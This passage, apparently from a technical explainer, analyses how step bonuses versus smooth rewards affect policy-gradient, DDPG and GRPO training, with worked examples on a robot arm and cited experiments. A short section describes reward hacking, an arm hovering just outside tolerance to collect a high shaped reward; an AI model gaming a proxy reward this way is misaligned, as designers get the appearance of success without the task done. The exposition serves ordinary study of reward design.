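# Step bonuses and smooth reward shaping in gradient-based reinforcement learning

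## Rewards, policies and step bonuses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The reward is a number given by a rule that the designer writes. Very often that rule is a threshold, where the agent earns nothing until some measured quantity crosses a line and a fixed bonus once it has. A threshold is easy to write and usually close to what the designer wants. But it gives the agent no feedback on its progress before the line, and it puts a jump into a training procedure that works by following slopes. Many designers therefore replace the threshold with a gradual reward, though an agent can sometimes collect that reward without finishing the task.

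### The learning loop

At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a single number. The environment changes in response, and the loop repeats. The state is the information about the present that determines what can happen next. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, used simulated machines as test cases. In these tests the agent observes the whole state, and an action is a list of real numbers, mostly torques on joints.

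The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with later rewards discounted. Lillicrap and colleagues multiply a reward by 0.99 for each step of delay, so a reward 50 steps away counts for about 60 per cent of its original value. The agent's task is to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over all the chance events in the environment and in the agent's own choices.

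A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a distribution over actions. Here the policy is a neural network, a function with thousands or billions of adjustable weights. The network can be small. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) controlled simulated robots with a network of two hidden layers of 64 units each. The network outputs the centre of a bell-shaped distribution, and the program draws the action from that distribution.

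Training is gradient ascent on the expected return. The algorithm estimates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the expected return. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to raise the return, gathers new experience and repeats. It cannot compute the gradient exactly because it has no exact model of the environment, so the result of training depends on how it estimates the gradient from samples.

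Raw returns are a poor basis for that estimate. A return of 30 may be excellent from a bad starting position and weak from a good one. Many algorithms therefore train a second network, the critic, to predict the expected future return from a state or a state-action pair. Subtracting this prediction from the actual return gives the action's advantage, which is how much better it did than expected in that situation.

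### Three families of algorithm

Score-function methods draw actions at random from the policy, then make each action more or less probable in proportion to how well the episode went after it. They are named after the gradient of the action's log-probability, which statisticians call the score. The reward enters only as a multiplier on this gradient. The algorithm never differentiates the reward, so the reward can have jumps. The simplest version, REINFORCE, published by Ronald Williams in 1992, multiplies the gradient by the return. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from Schulman and colleagues, multiplies it by an advantage and limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. It does this by clipping, which removes the incentive to move the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one more than, say, 20 per cent from 1. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled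 so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

Deterministic policy gradient methods use a policy that outputs one action for each state. The critic takes both the state and the action as input. The algorithm computes how the critic's prediction would change if the action shifted slightly, then adjusts the policy's weights so that the action moves in the direction that raises the prediction. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes this as backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a neural network, through the combined critic and policy. Lillicrap and colleagues developed this into deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which learned more than 20 simulated physics tasks using the same settings. A deterministic policy never tries anything new by itself, so DDPG adds noise to the actions while it gathers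 data. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, argue that the method assumes a value function that is differentiable in the action, and that sparse or discrete rewards can break this assumption.

Group-normalised methods come from language-model training, where the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the best-known of these methods, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). A critic for a language model is typically another model of comparable size, which requires extra memory and computation, and it is hard to train when only the last token receives a score. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but drops the critic. For each question, the policy generates a group of answers (64 in the DeepSeekMath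 experiments). An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. When the only reward comes at the end of the answer, every token in that answer gets the same advantage.

Suppose a checker pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 16 of the 64 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with other answers to the same prompt, which is why GRPO usually needs many samples per prompt. *OR Else* (2026) adds that how informative the estimate is depends on the size of the group and how varied its rewards are. GRPO is still a score-function method, but dividing by the group's standard deviation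 changes how the size of a reward affects the update.

### Three rewards for a robot arm

One example is a robot arm that must bring its hand within 5 cm of a target, which is nearly a standard benchmark. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) released a set of simulated tasks for the Fetch, an arm with seven joints. In the simplest task, the gripper has to reach a point in space. The policy chooses four numbers 25 times a second, three to move the gripper and one to open and close it.

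Write d for the distance between hand and target in centimetres. A designer could pay any of these at each time step:

- r = 1 if d is below 5, and r = 0 otherwise;
- r = −d;
- r = exp(−d²/2w²), a bell-shaped curve that peaks at the target and whose width the designer sets through w.

The rule that gives a reward of 1 inside 5 cm is a step bonus, meaning a reward that jumps by a fixed amount when a measured quantity crosses a threshold and is flat on either side. The negative distance and the bell-shaped reward are smooth rewards. They change gradually with the measured quantity, so a small improvement increases the reward slightly.

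| Distance to target | Step bonus | Minus the distance | Bell, w = 5 cm | Bell, w = 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 0 | −30 | below 0.0000001 | 0.32 |
| 10 cm | 0 | −10 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| 6 cm | 0 | −6 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 4 cm | 1 | −4 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 0 cm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Plappert and colleagues write their step the other way round, with 0 inside the tolerance and −1 outside. In an episode of fixed length this makes no difference to which policy is best. Over 50 steps, an arm that spends ten steps getting there and then stays put collects 40 under the one rule and −10 under the other, and the gap of 50 is the same for every policy. (If the episode ended on success the two rules would differ, because −1 per step rewards haste and 0 per step does not.)

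Researchers use both kinds of reward, sometimes in the same project. *CEIP* (2022), a paper on learning from demonstrations, trains its reaching agent on a step reward, but the demonstrations come from another agent trained on the negative distance to the goal. For tasks with a fixed goal, Lillicrap and colleagues give a smooth reward based on distance, and in some cases add a bonus within a small radius of the target.

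Reward shaping generally means adding to or transforming a reward to make learning easier. Wiewiora (2017), in *Reward Shaping*, traces the idea to animal training and defines it more narrowly as extra rewards for progress on top of the natural one, such as a win in a game or a profit in a financial problem. Adding a distance term to the arm's step bonus fits this narrower definition because success itself is still rewarded, but replacing the bonus with the bell removes that reward. Potential-based shaping adds the discounted change in a function of the state to the reward, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

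### Four properties of a reward

The terms "step", "sparse" and "hard to learn from" often appear together and are easy to confuse. The textbook chapter *Rewards* lists scale, magnitude, frequency and potential for exploitation as the choices a designer has to consider. For threshold rewards, the existence of a jump needs to be a separate item on that list.

A reward can change in jumps and still give continual feedback. Na and Lee designed such a reward for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The reward at each step depends on which band the forward speed falls in, with boundaries at 0, 1, 3 and 5. The equivalent for the arm is a reward that rises slightly at 25 cm, at 20 cm and so on down to 5 cm. This reward has more jumps than the single step bonus, but it makes it much easier for the policy to find improvements.

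How often a reward is informative is separate from whether it is smooth. A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, and a dense one is informative at most time steps. The bell with w = 5 cm has no jumps, but at 30 cm its value is less than a ten-millionth, so it is effectively flat for an arm that starts there. A non-zero reward can also be uninformative. The −1 that Plappert and colleagues give outside the tolerance never varies until the arm succeeds. Minus the distance can go flat too. In the Fetch pushing task, the standard dense reward is minus the distance between a puck and its goal, which doesn't change until the gripper touches the puck. *To the Max* (2024) reports that TD3, a refinement of DDPG, failed to learn the task with this reward.

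If the step bonus is the only reward term, multiplying it by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged. It makes REINFORCE's updates a hundred times larger at the same learning rate, but barely changes GRPO's advantages, because the group's standard deviation grows by the same factor. When the reward has several terms, the size of the bonus can change the best policy. The physical control tasks of Lillicrap and colleagues all include a small penalty for acting, and if such a penalty outweighs the reward the arm can get by reaching the target, the best policy is to keep still.

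Faithfulness to the goal is the hardest property to judge from a reward's formula. The bell with w = 20 cm gives a reward of 0.96 at 6 cm, where the arm has failed, and 0.98 at 4 cm, where it has succeeded. If the last two centimetres take any effort, hovering just outside the tolerance may well score higher. The step bonus separates success from failure exactly, but it can also be unfaithful. If the designer would also like the hand to arrive without knocking over a glass, the bonus is the same whether or not the glass falls.

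Many comparisons change several of these properties at once. Replacing the arm's step bonus with minus the distance removes the jump, provides feedback at every step, changes the reward scale, and shifts the objective from being inside 5 cm to being as close as possible. Na and Lee's threshold version of Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, is a stronger example. The walker earns 50 the first time it passes each of six distance marks. Na and Lee also removed the rewards for forward progress and staying upright, and set a penalty of 10 for falling. The six marks cap the total at 300, while DDPG averaged about 1,700 on the original reward. These changes don't invalidate Na and Lee's comparison of two algorithms on the same reward, but they do mean that DDPG's poor performance on the threshold version cannot be attributed to the jumps.

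The benchmark results of Plappert and colleagues show how much can hang on the distinction. They trained DDPG on step rewards and on dense ones, with and without hindsight experience replay, a technique that replays stored attempts as if the place the arm happened to reach had been the goal. Plain DDPG typically learned more easily from the dense reward. With hindsight replay the order reversed and the step reward did best. Replay of this sort leaves the jump exactly where it was and makes success common in the training data, which suggests that rarity, more than the jump, was holding plain DDPG back. Plappert and colleagues offer two reasons for the reversal: a critic has an easier job when it only has to separate success from failure, and a dense reward pushes the policy towards one particular strategy, such as turning an object straight towards its goal before the hand has a proper grip.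 The second of these concerns faithfulness and has nothing to do with jumps. (The reaching task itself settles nothing. All four set-ups solved it, and Plappert and colleagues warn that even partly broken programs sometimes do.)

A cleaner test would remove only the jump, by replacing the arm's step with a steep ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over the last millimetre before the 5 cm line. The ramp is almost exactly as sparse, as large and as faithful as the step. If an arm that starts 30 cm away learns no better from the ramp, the flat reward farther out is hindering it, rather than the jump.

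The measured reward that an algorithm trains on is a proxy reward, which stands in for what the designer wants. Reward hacking means raising the proxy without achieving the designer's goal, or in a way that undermines it, as the arm does when it hovers at 6 cm and collects a reward of 0.96 per step. Any smooth replacement for a step bonus is a new proxy, so the case for replacing the bonus depends on whether the jump harms learning and what removing it would make worse.

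## Theory: what a reward threshold does to the policy gradient

Score-function methods can use a step bonus because they climb the expected reward, an average over the policy's random actions. That average changes smoothly with the policy's weights even when the reward jumps. However, its slope is too small to measure far from the threshold, and close to the threshold it can be too steep for the size of the update. Deterministic policy gradient methods have a more basic problem with a step bonus. They need a derivative with respect to the action, and a step is flat on both sides of the threshold and vertical at it.

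### Why score-function methods can use a step

Suppose the robot arm makes a single decision, how far to move its hand along a line. The policy draws this distance a, in metres, from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Training adjusts m. The reward R(a) is 1 if a is at least the threshold c, and 0 otherwise.

The expected reward is the integral of R(a) × p(a), where p(a) is the probability density of the action a. When m shifts slightly, R(a) stays the same for every a and only the density changes, so the derivative with respect to m falls on p alone. For a normal distribution, the derivative of log p(a) with respect to m is (a − m)/s². This gives

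slope = average of R(a) × (a − m)/s².

A program can estimate the right-hand side by drawing actions, looking up the reward of each and averaging. It needs only the reward at each action, not how the reward behaves nearby. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) gives the general rule, which does not require the objective to be continuous or differentiable. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) proves a version for control tasks with many time steps. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true slope on average, even if the costs and the physics are discontinuous, provided that the policy is differentiable and its noise is normally distributed.

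*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) describes this estimator as a covariance between the reward and the score. If every action in a batch earns the same reward, that covariance is zero, and the batch provides no information about which way to move the policy parameters.

For the step bonus, the expected reward is just the chance that the action reaches c:

J(m) = Φ((m − c)/s),

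where Φ is the normal distribution function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Its derivative is

slope = φ((m − c)/s)/s,

where φ is the standard normal density, the familiar bell curve, with a height of 0.399 at its centre. The result is the density of the policy's own actions at the threshold. That makes sense, because the actions that land right on the line are the ones that a small shift in m would carry across it. In a real policy m is the output of a network, and the program multiplies this slope by the effect of each weight on m.

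A small experiment is consistent with the derivation. Levy and Ermon (2018), in *Deterministic Policy Optimization by Combining Pathwise and Score Function Estimators*, developed a method that does differentiate the reward, so they had to replace step rewards with sigmoids (smooth S-shaped curves). One of their tasks was Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill and earns 1 at the top. They also trained A3C, a score-function method with a critic, on the smoothed rewards and got results comparable to those with the original steps. These are simple classical tasks, but if the jump in reward were harmful to A3C, the harm should have shown up in them.

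### How fast the signal fades

The slope exists everywhere, but it falls off very quickly. The table uses a spread of s = 0.1, or 10 cm.

| Distance of m below the threshold | Chance of success | Slope | Samples for a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 3.99 | 2 |
| 0.1 (one spread) | 1 in 6 | 2.42 | 6 |
| 0.2 (two spreads) | 1 in 44 | 0.54 | 44 |
| 0.3 (three spreads) | 1 in 741 | 0.044 | 745 |
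| 0.5 (five spreads) | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.000015 | 3.5 million |

The last column is the number of actions the program must average before the random error in its estimate is as small as the slope itself. Averaging N samples divides the variance by N, so the required N is the variance of one sample's estimate divided by the square of the slope. If k is the distance to the threshold in spreads, this comes to

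N = (kφ(k) + Φ(−k))/φ(k)² − 1.

At two or more spreads, N is almost the same as the average wait for one success, because every failure contributes exactly zero to the estimate. At five spreads, the program averages millions of zeros and, with luck, one success with a value of about 50. According to the theory, therefore, most of the difficulty comes from how rarely the program succeeds, which fits the results of Plappert and colleagues with hindsight replay.

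Two common remedies do little five spreads from the threshold. Subtracting the expected reward as a baseline changes almost nothing there, because the expected reward is already almost zero, although at the threshold the same subtraction cuts the requirement from about 2 samples to 0.6. A larger bonus scales up the random error along with the slope, so the program still needs 3.5 million samples.

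A wide smooth reward does help. Replace the step with R(a) = Φ((a − c)/0.3), which climbs gradually from 0 to 1 and passes 0.5 at the threshold. Averaging over the policy's noise gives another normal distribution function whose width combines both spreads:

J(m) = Φ((m − c)/√(s² + 0.3²)).

With m again 0.5 below the threshold, the slope is 0.36, about 24,000 times the slope under the step. The program needs about 7 samples for a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. At the threshold, where the policy already succeeds half the time, the step gives the larger slope, 3.99 compared with 1.26 for the smooth reward.

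The width of the smooth reward matters much more than its smoothness. With a width of 0.001, or one millimetre, the reward has no jump, but the slope of the expected reward at a distance of 0.5 is within about a tenth of a per cent of the slope with the step. The formula therefore implies that, with a score-function method, an arm that starts far away should learn no better from a steep ramp than from the step.

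Randomness in the environment can also widen the curve. If the arm's motor added its own error with a spread of 0.3, the step bonus would have exactly the same expected reward as the smooth version. A step bonus can therefore be easier to learn from in a noisy task than in a perfectly predictable simulator, at least for a policy that starts far from the line.

Suppose one adjustable number x sets the probability p that a language model answers correctly, through the sigmoid p = 1/(1 + e^−x). The expected pass/fail reward is p, and its slope with respect to x is p(1 − p). If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, the slope is about one millionth.

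### Overshooting a narrow target

When the mean of a normal policy is near the threshold for a step bonus of 1, the slope of the expected bonus with respect to the mean is about 0.4/s, where s is the policy's standard deviation. The slope therefore gets steeper as s shrinks, which can make an ordinary update far too large.

With the arm's target half a metre away and the tolerance still 5 cm, the reward is 1 when a lies between 0.45 and 0.55 and 0 elsewhere. If the spread is 0.02 and the mean is exactly on the lower edge, the policy succeeds half the time and the slope is about 20. A plain gradient update moves the mean by the slope times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, the mean moves by 0.2 to 0.65, which is 10 cm, or five spreads, past the far edge.

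A single update has cut the policy's success rate from one half to about one in three million. At 0.65 the slope is about −0.00008. It points back towards the target, but even with the exact slope the policy would need about 5,000 more updates to return. A program that estimates the slope from samples would do worse, because so few of its samples would succeed.

The policy's narrow spread makes this so severe. With a spread of 0.1, the same learning rate would move the mean by less than 0.02, because a policy that wide extends past both edges of the band and the slopes at the two edges partly cancel.

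The natural reply is that hardly anyone trains with plain updates. Several standard tools would prevent this particular accident:

- A trust region limits how far the new policy may diverge from the old one. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits Bagnell and Schneider with studying policy gradients in this way in 2003. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two normal distributions with the same spread is half the square of the shift in spreads. A limit of 0.01 lets the mean move 0.14 spreads, or just under 3 mm.
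- With PPO's clipping set at 20 per cent, an action one spread above the old mean reaches the limit after the mean has moved about 4 mm.
- Adam, the optimiser that Levy and Ermon used, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. A step is then usually close to the learning rate itself, here 1 cm, however steep the slope is.

Clipping alone can still let a single huge step through, because the first update on each new batch starts from a ratio of exactly 1, where the clip has no effect. Clipping works well when the optimiser takes many small steps on each batch, as is normal in PPO, and an optimiser like Adam keeps those steps small.

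None of these tools helps a policy stuck on the flat part. A batch with no successes has an estimated gradient of exactly zero (with no baseline), so rescaling it has no effect. Sharp rewards can cause overshoot, which standard practice mostly handles, but the flat region is harder to deal with. This kind of overshoot is also specific to policies with continuous actions. In the language model example, the slope p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25, however confident the model gets.

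### Policy noise as heat

In the arm example, the policy's noise turns the step into a smooth curve. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) describes this smoothing with the heat equation from physics. For a fixed state and a fixed function that gives the value of each action, the average of that function over a normal policy with mean m and variance s² obeys the heat equation, with m as position and s² as time.

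A step bonus corresponds to a long rod that starts cold below c and hot above it. Over time, the sharp boundary spreads out and the temperature profile takes the S shape of Φ. More noise in the policy corresponds to letting the heat flow for longer.

Heat flow removes fine detail first. If the value of an action has regular ripples, the noise multiplies their height by exp(−2π²s²/λ²), where λ is the distance between peaks. With s = 0.1 m, ripples 10 cm apart shrink to about three billionths of their height, while broad hills a metre apart keep 82 per cent of theirs. A policy with some noise can therefore climb a broad hill without getting stuck on the ripples.

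But noise also flattens a narrow peak that the designer wants the policy to find. Suppose the 10 cm band gives a reward of 1 and a separate shelf one metre wide gives 0.5. A policy with a spread of 0.02 m averages 0.99 when centred on the band and 0.5 on the shelf. With a spread of 0.2 m, it averages only 0.20 on the band and 0.49 on the shelf. The shelf is therefore the better target at the wider spread, but if the designer plans to turn the noise off after training, the policy should learn to aim for the band, where it would then get the full reward of 1.

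Wang and colleagues tested both ends of this trade-off on a hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that had to learn to stand. They trained it with noise whose standard deviation was fixed at 0.005, 0.05, 0.5 or 5, using five random seeds for each. Training went well at 0.05 and 0.5. At 0.005 the returns swung widely and the hopper did not learn to stand. It also failed at 5. Before training, small changes to the policy's weights made the return jump around at every scale they plotted. Near the policy trained at 0.05, the return changed smoothly because the robot now moved stably.

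Their second case was a small drone, a quadrotor, restricted to a vertical plane and driven by two propellers. The propellers must push almost equally or the drone flips, so good policies occupy a tiny region. Wang and colleagues started training from the optimal policy, which they had computed with a classical control method. Performance collapsed after the first update and did not recover in 50 rounds of training. They attribute this to the noise erasing a very narrow peak.

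That explanation is plausible, and the collapse was not the overshoot described above, since they normalised every gradient and used a step size of 0.001. But they ran the quadrotor at only one noise level, 0.1, and estimated each gradient from only 16 episodes. A poor estimate could also have pushed the policy off a narrow peak. A run with less noise, or with many more episodes per update, would help distinguish between these explanations. The hopper result is stronger evidence because they compared noise levels directly.

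Both experiments used quadratic penalties for deviating from the desired position, with no step bonus. The roughness came from the way the robots move. In a chaotic system, a tiny change in an early action can lead to a very different outcome, so the return can be jagged even when the reward is smooth. The experiments are still relevant to step bonuses because averaging over noise works the same way whatever causes the roughness.

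*Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) used exact gradients in a small grid world to rule out sampling error. The shape of the objective still made optimisation difficult, and more random policies led to better solutions overall. Suh and colleagues add that losing a narrow optimum is sometimes desirable. In one example, a ball must strike a pivoting bar and transfer as much momentum as possible. Following the exact gradient without noise makes the ball hit harder until it misses the bar. With noise, some sampled throws miss before the average one does, so the best policy keeps the average throw a safe distance from the point where it would miss.

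### Shrinking the noise brings the jump back

A robot in use should normally take the best action it knows, without random noise. To achieve this, designers reduce the noise during training, let the algorithm learn the noise level, or switch the noise off after training. With a step bonus, the expected reward becomes more like a step again as the noise decreases.

| Spread s | Slope 10 cm below the threshold | Slope at the threshold |
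|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.42 | 3.99 |
| 0.05 | 1.08 | 7.98 |
| 0.02 | 0.00007 | 19.9 |
| 0.01 | less than 10⁻²⁰ | 39.9 |

Reducing the noise makes both problems worse. The slope becomes detectable only closer to the threshold, and it is steeper there. The area under the slope curve always equals 1, the size of the bonus, so with less noise the same total rise occurs over a narrower range.

If the algorithm learns s along with m, the gradient initially helps. When m is below the threshold, more noise raises the chance of success, so the slope with respect to s is positive. When m is five spreads below, this slope is five times the slope with respect to m, but it is still only 0.00007, and the algorithm has to estimate it from the same few successes. When m is above the threshold, the sign flips, because less noise now raises the chance of success. Reducing s is harmless while the threshold stays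 fixed, but if s has fallen to 0.02 and the threshold then moves 10 cm further away, the policy is five spreads short.

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* describes this loss of randomness as a general tendency of policy gradient methods, which can settle too early on a poor solution unless the designer adds a term to keep the policy varied. *Cord* (2026) proves a related result for masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in blanks. When small changes to the policy's output leave the reward unchanged, reducing the noise towards zero makes it almost certain that every sample in a group earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero. In the arm example, a group of 64 actions contains at least one success about 8 per cent of the time at three spreads, but only about once in 54,500 groups at five. *Cord* also notes that reducing exploration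 is sometimes reasonable, because a policy already well inside the rewarded region loses little by becoming precise.

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that reducing the noise is an ill-posed problem, one where tiny changes in the data can change the answer completely or leave no answer at all, because it amounts to running the heat equation backwards. In the ripple example, recovering ripples 10 cm apart after smoothing with s = 0.1 means multiplying them, and any measurement error, by about 370 million. The mathematics is standard, but it applies to recovering the original curve from the smoothed one alone. A training program samples new actions at each noise level, so it gets new information as it goes. The theorem is better read as a warning about instability than as a proof that reducing the noise must fail, and many systems do reduce it successfully.

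*Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) bounds how much return a policy can lose when its noise is turned off. If the return changes at a rate of at most L as the actions change, the loss is at most L × √d × s, where d is the number of action dimensions and s is the noise level. Reducing the noise lowers this bound but slows learning. For a fixed noise level, the number of episodes the theory requires grows as 1/ε³, where ε is the acceptable error, so halving the error takes 8 times as many episodes. If the noise must shrink along with ε so that the final noiseless policy is accurate too, the requirement grows as 1/ε⁷, or 1/ε⁵ when rewards and dynamics are smooth enough. Halving the error then takes 128 or 32 times as many episodes. Montenegro and colleagues present these figures to show that convergence is possible,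 not as a recipe for choosing the noise.

A step bonus breaks the assumption behind the bound, because the reward jumps by a fixed amount at the threshold and no finite L can satisfy the assumption there. If the mean is one millimetre short of the threshold and the spread is 0.1, the noisy policy succeeds almost half the time, but it always fails once the noise is switched off. If the mean is one millimetre past the threshold, switching off the noise raises the success rate from just over half to 100 per cent. In the one-sided example this may never matter, since training keeps pushing the mean up and switching off the noise then makes the policy succeed every time. It matters more when something, such as a penalty for effort, holds the policy near the threshold. The guarantees of Montenegro and colleagues also assume that the noise level stays fixed during training. They point out that learning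 the noise level, which is common practice, breaks all known guarantees of this type for the basic algorithms, regardless of the reward.

### Deterministic policy gradients

A deterministic policy has no noise to average over. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, showed that it nevertheless has a gradient, under certain conditions. Write μ(x) for the action that the policy takes in state x, and Q(x, a) for the expected return after taking action a in that state and following the policy from then on. The gradient is

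average over states of (effect of the weights on μ(x)) × (slope of Q(x, a) with respect to a, at a = μ(x)).

The advantage of this formula is lower variance. A score-function method has to sample many actions to find out which are better, while here the slope of Q gives the direction of improvement. Silver and colleagues expected the benefit to be greatest when actions have many dimensions, and their experiments supported that.

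The supplement to *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* requires the reward and its derivative with respect to the action to be continuous, and it places similar conditions on the environment's dynamics. A step bonus on the action violates this requirement because it jumps at the threshold. In the single-decision example, Q is the step itself, so its slope is zero at every action except c, where it is undefined. An arm therefore gets a gradient of zero whether it falls short by 50 cm or by a millimetre.

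This problem can persist in longer tasks. If the environment is deterministic and the step bonus is the only reward, the return depends only on which time steps the hand spends inside the tolerance. A small enough change in the action usually doesn't change which steps those are, so Q is flat between jumps. Randomness in the environment can smooth Q, just as motor error did for the score-function gradient, and so can a reward term that varies continuously with the action.

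The deterministic gradient is also what remains of the score-function gradient when the noise goes to zero. To see this, write the noisy action as m + s × w, where w is a standard normal variable. The score-function slope is the average of Q(m + sw) × w/s. If Q is smooth, then for small s

Q(m + sw) ≈ Q(m) + sw × Q′(m),

where Q′ is the slope of Q. Multiply by w/s and take the average. The first term vanishes because w averages to zero, and the second becomes Q′(m) because w² averages to 1. What is left is the deterministic gradient. Silver and colleagues prove the limit for a wide class of noise distributions that are exactly zero outside a bounded range. Na and Lee give a derivation for normal noise, which never quite reaches zero.

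With a step, the approximation fails at the threshold. The score-function slope there is 0.399/s, which grows without limit as s shrinks, while the slope everywhere else goes to zero, consistent with the table of shrinking spreads. The limit is an infinitely narrow spike with an area of 1, and a program that evaluates slopes at individual actions will almost never evaluate one exactly at the threshold.

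Suh and colleagues show how misleading this can be in practice. They study pathwise gradients, which keep the policy's noise but use a differentiable simulator to differentiate the reward along each sampled trajectory. With a step, every sample has a derivative of zero, so the average is zero too, even though the true slope of the expected reward is not. Because the samples are identical, a program that judges an estimate by the scatter of its samples would rate this one as fully reliable.

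A steep ramp only partly solves the problem for methods that differentiate the reward. Suppose the reward climbs from 0 to 1 over one millimetre at the threshold, and the policy is centred there with a spread of 0.1 metres. The slope is 1,000 inside the ramp and zero outside, and about one action in 250 lands inside. The pathwise estimate is now correct on average, but a batch of 64 actions misses the ramp about 77 per cent of the time. The pathwise estimate needs about 250 samples to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, while the score-function estimate needs about 2. Suh and colleagues call this effect empirical bias, because a typical batch looks consistent but is wrong.

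It is less clear how often this matters on real tasks. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, reproduced the effect with a very steep sigmoid and built a test that detects it. But on standard robot-control tasks they got strong results without such a test, using a method that weighted the two kinds of estimate by their measured variance at each time step. Ordinary variance seemed to be the larger problem there. However, those tasks were already differentiable, so the finding is little evidence about a reward with a deliberate step in it.

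Algorithms such as DDPG differentiate a critic rather than the true Q. The critic has a slope almost everywhere, so in practice the gradient near a step depends on how the critic happens to fit the jump. Na and Lee avoid using that slope by keeping s above zero. Their method updates the policy with the average of Q(m + sw) × w/s, which requires only the critic's values at nearby actions. They also include the same noise in the equation that defines Q, so the critic learns the value of a policy whose future actions are slightly random. The policy they deploy is still deterministic, and they prove limits on how far the smoothed values can be from the original ones.

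## Theory: how critics and normalised advantages respond to a jump

Most algorithms transform a reward before using it to update the policy. DDPG fits a critic to it, and GRPO rescales it within a group of answers. A critic fitted to a step can have slopes that push the policy in the wrong direction. GRPO handles a step reasonably well when each group contains both successes and failures, but its rescaling can make a smooth reward more erratic than a step.

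### Fitting a smooth critic to a step

DDPG trains its critic to minimise the squared difference between its prediction for each stored action and a target. The target is the reward plus the discounted value that a slowly updated copy of the critic gives to the policy's next action. As Na and Lee point out, this penalises wrong values but not wrong slopes, and the policy update uses only the critic's slope with respect to the action. Suppose the critic's error is a ripple that swings 0.01 either way, with peaks 0.05 apart. It adds only 0.00005 to the average squared error, but its slope reaches 1.26 in both directions, enough to reverse the sign of a true slope of 1.

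This kind of error is likely at a step because the usual neural networks are continuous and can only approximate a jump. If the network blurs the step into a steady climb, a policy just short of the threshold gets a useful slope that the true Q lacks. But smooth approximations often overshoot, with a dip before the jump and a peak after it. A truncated Fourier series (a sum of sine waves) overshoots a jump by about 9 per cent of the jump's height, however many waves it includes. A policy on the side of the dip farther from the threshold gets a slope that points away from the reward.

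Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The problem with DDPG*, found both outcomes in an almost trivial task. The agent starts at position 0 on a line and can move up to 0.1 left or right at each step. Any move below zero earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so even the smallest first step to the left succeeds. Across 10,000 random seeds, DDPG failed in 6 per cent of runs with its standard exploration noise, and still failed in about 1 per cent when the agent instead took a random action one time in ten.

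In those remaining failures the policy always moved right at full speed, although the stored data kept including successes. Matheron and colleagues traced this to a deadlock:

1. Before the agent finds any reward, the early updates push the policy to one end of its range, here +0.1.
2. The critic learns a value of 1 for moves that end below zero and 0 for everything else. For a policy that never succeeds by itself, this is correct.
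3. The critic's slope at +0.1 is zero, so the policy stays where it is.
4. Because the policy doesn't change, the critic's targets don't change either.

More successes in the data do not break the deadlock. Stuck runs stayed stuck when Matheron and colleagues switched to collecting data with the optimal policy after 20,000 steps. Runs that found the reward early were more likely to succeed. Every run that found it within 50 steps succeeded, compared with 87 per cent of those that had not found it after 1,600. This fits the benefit of hindsight replay, which supplies successes from the start of training.

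The policy drifted right in about half of all runs, so the deadlock should have been far more common than the 1 per cent observed. Matheron and colleagues attribute the difference to the network blurring the step, which usually leaves enough slope to pull the policy back. In one failed run, they instead found a dip in the critic's values between +0.1 and the rewarded actions, which left +0.1 on a local peak. In this task, the critic's inability to represent a sharp jump therefore helped far more often than it hurt.

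They also tried a version of DDPG that uses the critic's values instead of its slope. It samples 100 actions and moves the policy towards the one with the highest value. The success rate quickly reached 100 per cent, which is good evidence that the slope was at fault. However, sampling the whole range of actions becomes impractical when an action has many dimensions.

### A one-state example and Soft DPG

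Na and Lee used an even simpler example, with a single state, an action between −1 and 1, and a reward of 1 if the action lies within a small distance of 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They trained DDPG on it, then plotted the critic's value and the size of its slope for every action. The value varied irregularly and the slopes were noisy. Because they plotted only the slope's size, the plot is evidence of spurious slopes but doesn't show their direction.

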